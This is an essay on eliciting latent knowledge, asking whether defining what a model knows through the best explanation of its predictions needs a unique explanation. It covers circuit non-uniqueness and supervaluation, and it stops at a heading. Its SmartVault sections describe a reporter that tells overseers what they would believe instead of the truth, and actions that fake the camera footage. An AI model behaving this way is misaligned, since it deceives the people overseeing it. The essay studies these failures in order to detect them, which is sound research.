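# Whether explanation-based definitions of model knowledge require a unique best explanation

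## Defining what a model knows by explaining its predictions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report facts that its computation relies on but that its outputs do not show. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, posed the problem in December 2021. Researchers still start from ARC's formulation. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying strengths of oversight, describes its aim in ARC's terms. Any solution presupposes an account of what it means for a model to know something. On one account, a model knows a fact if the best explanation of its predictions uses something inside the model that tracks the fact. But a network's predictions may have several equally good explanations, and these may differ on what the network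 knows.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault. The building holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators, which its owner does not know how to operate. So the owner trains a network, the predictor, to forecast what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure runs through many action sequences. People, or a model trained to copy their judgements, rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video gets the highest rating.

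Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might leave a fake on the pedestal or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the forecast videos would look equally good. More cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough search may find actions that make the diamond look safe on all of them when it isn't.

Yet the predictor forecast the video correctly. To predict what a camera will show after it has stopped showing the room, a network must somehow have registered the change. This is the intuition behind saying that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. ARC proposes attaching a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the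 answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool the person, which is when the owner most needs a correct answer.

The direct translator is the right reporter because it passes on what the predictor knows, so much depends on what "knows" means. In ARC's problem statement, a method succeeds if the trained model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some alternative. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks because they have no formal definition of it.

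Definitions used elsewhere do not fill the gap. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces a common test for language models to Petroni and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence about it, such as one missing the name of Germany's capital. The same paper notes that a model may complete equivalent sentences inconsistently. The test cannot be applied to the vault, because the predictor outputs videos, and the video of a safe diamond can match the video of a well-faked one pixel for pixel.

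A definition that can separate these cases has to look at what happens inside the network. How much it should require of the network's internals is an old question. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), which builds on the work of the philosopher Martin Davies, describes two extremes. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and consults it. Neural networks do not do this, since their weights simply determine how they process an input. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces the behaviour. The paper defends an intermediate notion, tacit knowledge, which depends on the causal structure behind the behaviour. ARC's criteria also fall between the two extremes.

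### ARC's criteria for knowledge

ARC does its research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which the method fails. In a typical counterexample the trained model *M*, given input *x*, answers question *Q* with *A* although another answer, *A′*, is better. This counts against the method only if *M* knew better. An appendix to the 2021 report, under the heading "What does 'knowledge' mean?", lists seven features that together strongly suggest that it did:

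- *Q* is unambiguously about something in the real world, *Z*, and the reading of *Q* is straightforward both on *x* and on all the relevant training examples.
- *A* and *A′* are very different answers. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity or the vagueness of its definition.
- *Z* has observable effects, and the human approximately understands them, though other things the human does not understand may affect the observations too.
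- The AI understands everything relevant about how the human uses language. It can predict what people would say about the concepts involved, including in hypothetical cases and about how *Z* affects observations, and it would answer *Q* correctly wherever the human could estimate *Z* correctly, if doing so lowered its loss (the error score that training minimises).
- *Z* matters to the loss: the best output depends on *Z*, and the relative losses of different outputs would be very different if *Z* had been different.
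- Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with *Z*, and that correlation is causally responsible for *M* achieving a lower loss.
- On *x* in particular, *M*'s outputs get a significantly lower loss in the real world, where *A′* is right, than they would in a counterfactual where *A* was the better answer, and this holds because of that same feature.

Most of the list guards against quibbles about the question, the person asking it and the task. The requirement on the model itself is that it has a feature that correlates with *Z* and lowers its loss. Suppose that *Z* is whether someone has put a picture in front of the lens, and that the predictor computes a number that is high whenever someone has. This number lowers the loss because, without it, the predictor would forecast an empty pedestal after the theft while the real camera still showed a diamond. A number that rose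 with tampering but did not affect the forecast would fail the criterion.

The causal requirement affects what counts as evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites 2022 work by Burns and colleagues, who found directions in a language model's activations that recover truth-related information, without directly supervising the internal states. Finding such a direction establishes a correlation, but testing whether the model's performance depends on it requires a further experiment that changes the activations along that direction and measures the effect on the outputs.

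The requirement about *x* in particular is also needed because a predictor may contain a good tampering detector that misses a new trick. If the predictor still forecasts the right video in that case, something other than the detector explains its success, so the detector's general usefulness does not show that the predictor knew about this theft.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that these features are necessary for knowledge, or that they know how to test for them in an arbitrary situation. They do not treat the features as strictly sufficient either. A breaker might describe a case with all seven features in which the model intuitively still did not know, and the builder would then have to argue the point. Until someone solves the problem, they write, human judgement is the final arbiter. They defend this loose standard on practical grounds, because every method they had examined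 failed in cases where nobody would doubt that the model knew.

That defence works for someone looking for failures, but less well for other purposes. Christiano later called the missing definition the main way ELK is not well-defined, and said he would like to fix it. He added that the gap is a bigger problem for arguments that ELK is impossible, since they often rely on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows anything. In the same discussion he reduced the criteria to the single condition that a model knows the value of some quantity when it behaves differently depending on that value, in order to get a lower loss.

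### From lower loss to explanation

If we say that a correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss, we are making a claim about why the model predicts well. Assessing that claim requires an explanation of the model's predictions, in addition to the correlation and the loss. The explanation must cover how the network computes the feature, what the feature feeds into, and what the model would have predicted if the feature had taken another value.

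ARC's treatment of borderline cases already leaned toward defining knowledge through explanations. In one case, an AI thinks of flu in terms of viruses while its overseers believe in miasma. When ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should tell the overseers that miasma was present, because something real is causing the pattern of illness that they use the word to explain. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should not report miasma, even though the pattern looks the same to the overseers. The two cases differ in the reason for the pattern, but that reason lies in the world. To say what a model knows, we also need the reasons inside the model for its predictions.

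*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, starts from the observation that "the diamond appears to remain in the vault" is a specific pattern of predictions. The pattern involves millions of pixels, consistent views from several cameras, and an object whose position and appearance stay nearly constant. One explanation of why the predictor outputs this pattern is that training made it match reality, and reality has these regularities. ARC calls this the teleological explanation. It is correct, but it applies equally to every predictor that training has made accurate, so it cannot show how those predictors differ.

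The other kind, a *mechanistic explanation*, is an account of why a network's weights produce a particular pattern of outputs on a given distribution of inputs. It should be possible to give one without mentioning how the weights came about, because once training has fixed them, they determine what the network does. The explanation will differ from one predictor to the next. A simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic and assume that their properties persist. A more elaborate one might simulate physics, and the diamond would then persist on screen because photons keep bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC does not expect anyone to *prove* that the weights of such a simulator give rise to stable objects, but hopes for an explanation in some weaker sense.

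This notion differs slightly from the criterion about loss, because a mechanistic explanation accounts for a model's outputs, while loss compares those outputs with what actually happened. Analyzing the weights can show that some internal variable drives the forecast, but we can call it the *tampering* variable only if it also rises and falls with actual tampering on the inputs in question. To establish what a model knows, an explanation must therefore include how its variables correspond to the world.

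### The general definition

Put together, these pieces give the following definition:

*A model knows P on input x if the best explanation of its predictions supports P on x.*

The *best explanation* is one that no other beats on a stated measure of quality. An explanation *supports* a claim on an input if the values of its intermediate variables on that input imply the claim. Suppose the best explanation of the SmartVault predictor has a variable for whether the lens is covered, and this variable is on for some planned heist. Then the explanation supports "someone has tampered with the camera", and the predictor knows it, whatever the video looks like. If the variable is on but nobody has touched the camera, the predictor has at most a false belief. ARC's criteria require the better answer to be true, and the definition needs the same requirement if "knows" is to keep its ordinary sense.

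The definition is a reconstruction from ARC's criteria and its later work on explanation, and ARC has not proposed it itself. The closest published version comes from a critic, who complained in an online discussion that the 2022 approach simply defines "the predictor knows P" to mean that there is a mechanistic explanation of the outputs that starts from P in the predictor's model of the world. The critic argued that this makes the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation of safe-looking videos still applies, and the definition rules that out.

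ARC replied that people can judge many cases before they have a definition. They can look for a network that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no explanation of its behaviour separates them. They can also avoid the word "know" and look for a network that plans elaborate tampering which no explanation distinguishes from the normal case. The reply seems right. On this view, clear cases can refute the proposed definition and test any rule for applying it.

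### A unique explanation and a unique verdict

The phrase "the best explanation" assumes that a best explanation exists and that it is unique. The first assumption fails if, for every explanation, a slightly longer and more accurate one is better. Even if a best explanation exists, it may not serve the definition's purpose. If the best explanation is a complete list of the network's multiplications and additions, its variables are single activations, which may not determine whether any claim about diamonds is true.

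*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives some reason for optimism. It argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, and that how well a proposed explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been more guarded. In 2022 it had no adequate notion of explanation, only candidates, including its own work on heuristic arguments (reasoning that falls short of proof and that further considerations can overturn). ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds the worry that explanations may be hard to find even after someone has settled what they are. It can offer no simple intuitive story for why the search should be tractable, and it names this as a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. If the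 search is hopeless, there could be a fact about what a model knows that nobody can establish, which would make the definition useless in practice but not false.

The definition also assumes that there is only one best explanation. Even if an implicit explanation exists, several may tie on whatever measure one adopts, such as brevity, accuracy or success in predicting the effect of interventions. "The best explanation" then refers to nothing, much as "the tallest building in town" refers to nothing when two buildings are equally tall and no other is taller.

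If two towers could each count as the tallest building and both are brick, then the tallest building is brick whichever one is meant. Explanations can likewise differ while agreeing on the claim in question. In one of ARC's illustrations, a predictor might store what is at every position in space, while a person thinks in terms of a single variable for the diamond's location, which a short loop over the positions can compute. An explanation in terms of positions and one in terms of the diamond's location have different intermediate variables, but both settle whether the diamond is in the vault. Even contradictory explanations can agree on a claim. Suppose that under one explanation the predictor infers a theft only from a hand crossing the frame, and under another it infers the theft only from a jump in the timestamps. Both imply that the predictor knows about the theft, although they differ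 on how it knows.

In other cases, equally good explanations support different conclusions about what the model knows. For example, two explanations might fit the predictor's ordinary forecasts equally well, one in which an internal variable tracks the diamond and another in which it tracks whatever diamond-like object is in front of the camera. In ordinary footage, that object is always the diamond. But if a thief leaves a fake behind and the variable stays on, only the first explanation supports interpreting the variable as "the diamond is in the vault".

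The definition therefore requires only that all the best explanations of a predictor's behaviour agree on whether they support P on *x*. This unique verdict is possible even when there are several best explanations. The requirement applies to one claim and one input at a time, so the same explanations may agree that the camera is switched on and disagree about the diamond.

Where the verdicts do split, the definition gives no answer without a further rule. There are four candidates:

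- *Every-explanation rule:* the model knows P on *x* only if all best explanations support P on *x*.
- *Any-explanation rule:* the model knows P on *x* if at least one best explanation supports P on *x*, a reading that ARC's criterion invites by requiring only that there be *some* suitable feature.
- *Breaking or merging ties:* a further criterion selects one of the best explanations, or a procedure weights or combines them, and the result decides.
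- *Comparison with a reference explanation:* researchers fix one explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data in advance and check whether it still accounts for what the model does on a new input, which is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection.

When all the best explanations agree, the every-explanation rule, the any-explanation rule and any tie-break give the same answer. Comparison with a reference explanation can instead show that the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason, which might be a thief with a fake or a clever new defence absent from the trusted data.

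## How one network comes to have several equally good explanations

Whether two explanations tie depends on how we score them. Researchers mostly score an explanation on how well it reproduces the network's behaviour, how well it predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internal states, and how short it is. Many explanations that tie on one of these measures differ on another, but some tie on all three.

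### Scoring an explanation

Work on mechanistic explanation often starts from a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and the connections between them. To test whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour, researchers switch off the rest of the network, or overwrite it with uninformative values, and count how often the circuit still gives the right output. The test measures only outputs, so a lookup table listing every input with its output would also pass.

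Interventions test claims about the inside of the network. Suppose an explanation of the SmartVault predictor has a variable for whether the lens is covered, and places this variable in a particular group of neurons. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs the predictor on footage from a clear lens, but overwrites those neurons with their activations on footage from a covered one. If the explanation is right, the forecast should change as if the variable had flipped from "clear" to "covered". *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) scores an explanation by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of such interventions in which the explanation and the network give the same output.

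An explanation's score can depend heavily on which intervention the experimenter picks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with the ones they had on other capital questions barely changed the preference, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The explanation that these neurons hold the name of the capital would do well on the zeroing test and fail the replacement test.

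The lookup table is a poor explanation because it is so long. Researchers measure an explanation's length in components, connections or logic gates, and must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter one.

### Surprise accounting

One solution is to measure both in the same unit. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, asks how surprising a behaviour remains once we have the explanation, and adds the surprise of the explanation itself:

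*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation*

Both terms are in bits, and lower totals are better. Each binary fact that an explanation states without a reason adds one bit. If the explanation then assigns probability *p* to each of *N* outputs, the outputs add *N* log₂(1/*p*) bits.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the circuit's top and bottom halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

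| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, which makes one bit per input. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random input pairs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per input.

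The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of places, each made up of a place in the top half and its counterpart in the bottom half. In the leftmost layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125.

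Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this takes another 7 bits and completes the explanation. The bottom half is the negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always true.

The two middle explanations differ by less than a tenth of a bit, although one describes 15 features of the circuit that the other ignores. If we counted one extra bit for the pattern of NOT gates, their order would reverse. Someone who had found only these two would have almost no reason to prefer either. This near-tie arises because the search is unfinished, and it stops mattering once someone finds the 23-bit explanation.

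Explanations can still tie exactly after the search is over. We can describe the bottom half of the circuit as the negation of the top, or the top as the negation of the bottom, and each description takes 23 bits. Similar ties arise whenever a network has interchangeable parts, such as two neurons that do the same job, because an explanation could cite either one.

ARC suggests deciding when to stop searching by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect an explanation with a lower score, but any number of explanations could share the lowest score.

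### Which ties matter

Ties matter for the definition of knowledge only if the tied explanations support different claims. Each explanation sorts the inputs into groups, with two inputs in the same group if they leave the explanation's intermediate variables in the same state. Because the variables do not distinguish between inputs in a group, the explanation supports a claim about one of them only if the claim is true of all of them. Two explanations therefore support the same claims exactly when they sort the inputs into the same groups.

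Many ties are between relabelled versions of the same explanation. A variable for "the diamond is present" and a variable for "the diamond is absent" sort the inputs identically, and so do the two 23-bit descriptions of ARC's circuit. Relabelling can be harder to spot in more complicated cases. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

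They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. They then scored how similar the networks' internal representations were. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the score measures sameness by degree, whereas support for a claim can be all or nothing. For example, a list sorted upwards and the same list sorted downwards support exactly the same claims about which numbers it contains, because reversing either one gives the other.

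Other explanations describe the same process in different amounts of detail. If the detailed description fixes the values of the coarser one's variables, it supports everything the coarser one supports, and usually more. Comparing them will then show a difference even if both are correct. Sun and Toneva define every interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that definitions of equivalence became pathological without one. The definition of knowledge needs the same restriction. If a pixel-level account and an object-level account are equally good, the extra claims in the pixel-level account do not contradict the object-level one.

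A network may also contain several mechanisms for the same job. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Small changes to the set-up led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran more than one in parallel. An explanation of such a network is incomplete if it describes only one of its algorithms. Suppose the SmartVault predictor has one detector for covered lenses and another for tampered timestamps, and both fire during a theft. We could explain the forecast with either detector, and the two explanations would support different claims. But they don't conflict about how the predictor works, and an explanation that includes both detectors would support both claims.

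That leaves rival explanations, which describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but cannot both be right about how the network produces it. When two rivals are equally good but sort the inputs differently, we cannot resolve the disagreement by translating one into the other or by adding a missing mechanism.

### Two switches

A very small network is enough to produce such a tie. Two switches, *a* and *b*, feed a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Write 10 for the input on which *a* is on and *b* is off. Here are two explanations of how the network arrives at its output:

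- *Explanation 1:* the network works out whether at least one switch is on (OR) and whether both are on (AND). It outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false.
- *Explanation 2:* the network works out whether only *a* is on and whether only *b* is on. It outputs 1 if either is true.

| Input | Output | Explanation 1: OR, AND | Explanation 2: only *a*, only *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
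| 01 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Explanation 1 sorts the inputs into {00}, {01, 10} and {11}, and Explanation 2 sorts them into {00, 11}, {10} and {01}. On input 11, Explanation 1 supports "both switches are on". Explanation 2 does not, because its variables would be in the same state if both switches were off. On input 10, Explanation 2 supports "switch *a* is on". Explanation 1 does not, because its variables would be in the same state if only switch *b* were on. On every input, both explanations give the same answer about whether the two switches match.

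The switches themselves do not count as intermediate variables. If they did, every explanation would support every truth about the switches, and even a network that ignored switch *b* would count as knowing the position of *b*.

Both explanations reproduce all four outputs and have the same length, with two intermediate variables and three gates each (counting "*a* and not *b*" as one gate). Interventions will often distinguish between them. In a network whose only two hidden neurons compute OR and AND, those neurons take the same values on inputs 01 and 10, so no internal state could represent "only *a*", and Explanation 2 fails.

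But now take a network with three hidden neurons:

*h₁ = a*, *h₂ = b*, *h₃ = max(0, a + b − 1)*, and *output = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃*.

The third neuron is active only when both switches are on. We can find the variables of both explanations in this network by adding and subtracting activations:

- For Explanation 1, OR is *h₁ + h₂ − h₃* and AND is *h₃*. The output is OR minus AND.
- For Explanation 2, "only *a*" is *h₁ − h₃* and "only *b*" is *h₂ − h₃*. The output is their sum.

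By adjusting the neurons in the right proportions, an experimenter can change any of these four quantities while holding its partner fixed. Some of the resulting combinations never occur on ordinary inputs. Setting OR to 0 and AND to 1 gives an output of −1, and setting "only *a*" and "only *b*" both to 1 gives an output of 2. If we read any output above one half as 1 and anything lower as 0, the first output matches Explanation 1's prediction of 0, and the second matches Explanation 2's prediction of 1. Each explanation passes every interchange intervention on its own variables, so the two remain tied on all three kinds of test.

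Both translations from activations to variables are simple sums, so this does not depend on an exotic translation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that practically any algorithm can fit a network if the translation is unrestricted.

These explanations conflict if each is supposed to give the complete list of quantities through which the switches affect the output, which is how people usually intend a mechanistic explanation. They could instead be partial views of a network that holds all the information, since the three hidden neurons together distinguish all four inputs, and OR, AND, "only *a*" and "only *b*" can all be read from those neurons. But a fuller description that covers both explanations has three intermediate variables instead of two, so it scores worse than either on a measure that rewards brevity. To prefer it, we would have to change the measure or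 the level of detail.

### Exhaustive search in small networks

The two-switch network is an illustration with hand-chosen weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for equally good explanations of trained networks. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine a single value for it. They asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability determine a single explanation.

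They distinguish two strategies for finding an explanation. In *where-then-what*, researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. They judge the circuit by its error, meaning how far its outputs depart from the behaviour, and the interpretation by whether it consistently matches the neurons' activations to the values of the logic gates those neurons are supposed to implement. In *what-then-where*, researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its variables. They judge the result by interchange intervention accuracy.

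The networks were small multi-layer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next, and they learned Boolean functions such as XOR. They were small enough for Méloux and colleagues to enumerate the candidate explanations instead of relying on a search method that might miss some. For one XOR network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

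When they started from algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are ways of placing an algorithm's variables in the network that pass every intervention test and use no more of the network than they need. They found no unique answer at any stage. Several circuits worked, single circuits had several interpretations, different algorithms fitted the network, and one algorithm fitted in different places.

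This small circuit has hundreds of interpretations because each neuron can be read in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both switches are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. If we count activations above 0.3 as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if we raise the threshold to 0.7, it computes AND. We could also count activations below the threshold as "true", in which case the neuron computes NOR or NAND. With four readings per neuron, a few neurons allow hundreds of combinations, and under some of them the whole circuit computes XOR.

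Most of these combinations may be harmless for the definition of knowledge. The interpretations listed in the appendix of Méloux and colleagues all begin with AND and OR gates or their negations. These gates treat 01 and 10 alike, and a circuit needs at least two different ones to compute XOR, so every listed interpretation sorts the inputs as Explanation 1 does. Under the test of support, they are relabelled versions of one another. Some of the 159 mappings also place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which does not change what the algorithm supports. It is more worrying that different algorithms can pass the same intervention tests, and Méloux and colleagues describe some of the surviving explanations as incompatible. The large totals show how little the criteria constrain an explanation, but they greatly overstate the number of possible disagreements about what the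 network knows.

The ambiguity persisted when the experimenters trained networks on several functions at once, changed the length of training, or added noise. Larger networks had more explanations. A check on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gave a similar result.

An independent replication, *How far can observation take us*, used an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It found several circuits with perfect accuracy, including pairs with the same number of connections, so the number of connections does not always identify a single best circuit. The replication then tested the leading circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range, such as 10 in place of 1. When the original network had been trained without noise, one circuit performed better on noisy inputs and another performed better outside the normal range, so which is "best"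 depends on the test.

XOR has only four inputs, and a richer task might rule out explanations that four inputs cannot. But a larger network could allow more explanations, as it did in these experiments. Nobody can enumerate every explanation of a large language model, so we can't tell from toy results which effect is stronger at that scale.

### Non-uniqueness in language models

Several studies from 2026 looked for multiple explanations in already-trained language models. The most popular test case is indirect object identification. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, and should complete it with "Mary".

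Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, for circuits that can do this task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were 100% accurate. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. As the researchers extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a working circuit with just three connections, and found good alternatives after removing any one of those three connections.

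Researchers already knew that language models have backup components, which take over when someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their result is different because the alternative circuits coexist in normal operation, but their own figures leave this in doubt. When they removed only the smaller circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although the model still had 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections. The other circuit can do the task in isolation, but not when it is missing 96 connections and the rest of the model is present. It therefore may not be what does the task in the intact network.

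Even circuits with little overlap may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. They varied how common the words in the task were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word-frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when they swapped internal states between common and rare words. As a control, they trained small networks to use different components for two rules, and their method detected the difference. On this evidence, many of the supposed alternatives are samples from a set of interchangeable circuits,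 much like the relabelled explanations of XOR.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this holds in general. He ran the search for the GPT-2 task under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and obtained 7,561 circuits. The median pair shared 4% of its connections. The score for agreement between the circuits' behaviour was 0.015, where 0 is chance. He also derived from each circuit a plain statement of where in the model the behaviour arises, which was early layers for 47.9% of the circuits and late layers for 43.6%. Differences in circuit size explained part of this disagreement, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when size was held constant and left out of the statement.

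These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. The choice of method seems to matter a great deal. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits found for the same task by two ways of scoring components overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. But explanations from different methods are not necessarily tied for best, because the definition of knowledge requires comparing them on one stated measure, and many of Mahale's circuits came from different measures. Even with the evaluation measure fixed, 59.4% of pairs still had different statements, though other settings continued to vary. His study covers one model and one task.

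Some apparent ties between explanations may come from treating several behaviours as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of circuits for variants of the same task. Each circuit also worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. If the model handles the variants differently, two circuits for "the task" can each correctly explain its behaviour on some of the inputs without being competing explanations.

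A network can also have several equally good explanations because its neurons' contributions overlap. In a further experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying 12 selected neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" usually made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In some of the questions where copying all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened in 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third, and it was more common when the model was less confident in its answer.

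The neurons' effects mostly added up, and the model changed its answer once the total was large enough. Two separate subsets can each reach that threshold without being competing explanations of the model.

The language-model studies compare circuits by their connections, their location and their effect on outputs. None of these comparisons shows whether two tied explanations support different claims about what the model knows. Even Mahale's contradiction between early and late layers is about where a computation happens, and two explanations could place it in different layers while attributing the same knowledge to the model. The clearest case of a tie that changes what we conclude a network knows is still a small one like the two switches, where we can list every internal state and see which inputs it distinguishes.

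## Attributing knowledge only when every best explanation supports it

When a network's best explanations disagree, the cautious response is the every-explanation rule, which credits the network only with what they agree on.

### Stating the rule

Let *B* be the set of best explanations of a network's behaviour. For an explanation *E* and an input *x*, let *G(E, x)* be the group of inputs that *E*'s variables do not distinguish from *x*. Then:

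*The model knows P on x if and only if, for every E in B, P is true of every input in G(E, x).*

To apply the rule, we can pool the groups *G(E, x)* from all the best explanations. The model knows exactly the claims that are true throughout the pool. *B* must contain at least one explanation, because otherwise every claim would trivially count as known.

In the network with two switches, the pool for input 10 is {01, 10}, because Explanation 1 groups these inputs together. The model therefore knows that exactly one switch is on, but not which one. On input 11, the pool is {00, 11}, so the model knows only that the switches match, although Explanation 1 supports the stronger claim that both are on.

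The main argument for the rule is that its results do not depend on an arbitrary choice. If we chose between the two explanations by tossing a coin, the coin would determine whether the model knows on input 11 that both switches are on, even though the network would be the same either way.

The rule also keeps attributions consistent. Every best explanation supports everything the rule says the model knows, so the attributed claims can contradict one another only if every best explanation supports contradictory claims. This consistency is more useful for describing a model's beliefs than its knowledge, since known claims are true and true claims cannot contradict one another.

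What the model knows is also closed under conjunction. If it knows P and knows Q, it knows "P and Q", because both are true throughout the pool. This depends on how we define support. If an explanation could support a claim that was true of only 95% of the inputs in a group, P and Q might fail on different inputs, and "P and Q" might be true of only 90%. The model could then know P and know Q without knowing "P and Q".

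Under this rule, researchers can show that the model does not know P by finding one explanation in *B* that fails to support P. To show that it does know P, they need the whole of *B*, since any explanation they missed might not support P.

### Truth on every admissible reading

Logicians developed the same idea for sentences that seem to be neither true nor false. Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, applied it to names that refer to nothing. He found no plausible reason to call "Pegasus has a white hind leg" either true or false, but he still wanted "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" to be a truth of logic.

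His solution considers every possible way of filling these gaps with "true" or "false", each of which is a *classical valuation*. A *supervaluation* counts a sentence as true if every classical valuation makes it true, and as false if every one makes it false. The Pegasus sentence is true on some classical valuations and false on others, so it still has no truth value. But each classical valuation makes either the sentence or its negation true, so the supervaluation counts the "or" sentence as true.

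In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) extended the method to vague language. On his account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise. He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red, with no other colours in the range. It is indefinite whether the blob is pink and indefinite whether it is red. But every way of drawing the line puts the blob on exactly one side, so "the blob is pink or red" is true and "the blob is pink and red" is false. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite, because some ways of drawing the lines make it both and others don't.

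Similarly, we can treat each best explanation as an admissible reading of "what the network knows". On input 10, "the model knows that switch *a* is on" is true under Explanation 2 and false under Explanation 1, so by Fine's standard it would be indefinite whether the model knows this. Under the every-explanation rule as stated, the model does not know it. The rule therefore treats a claim on which the explanations disagree the same as a claim that none of them supports.

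The comparison with vagueness works best if there is no fact about which explanation is correct. Speakers never settled where pink ends and red begins, so no line is the correct one. But if one of two rival explanations correctly describes how the network works, and we cannot determine which by testing, then the model knows whatever that explanation supports. The every-explanation rule would then be a cautious estimate of the model's knowledge instead of a definition of it.

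### Lewis on tied systems of laws

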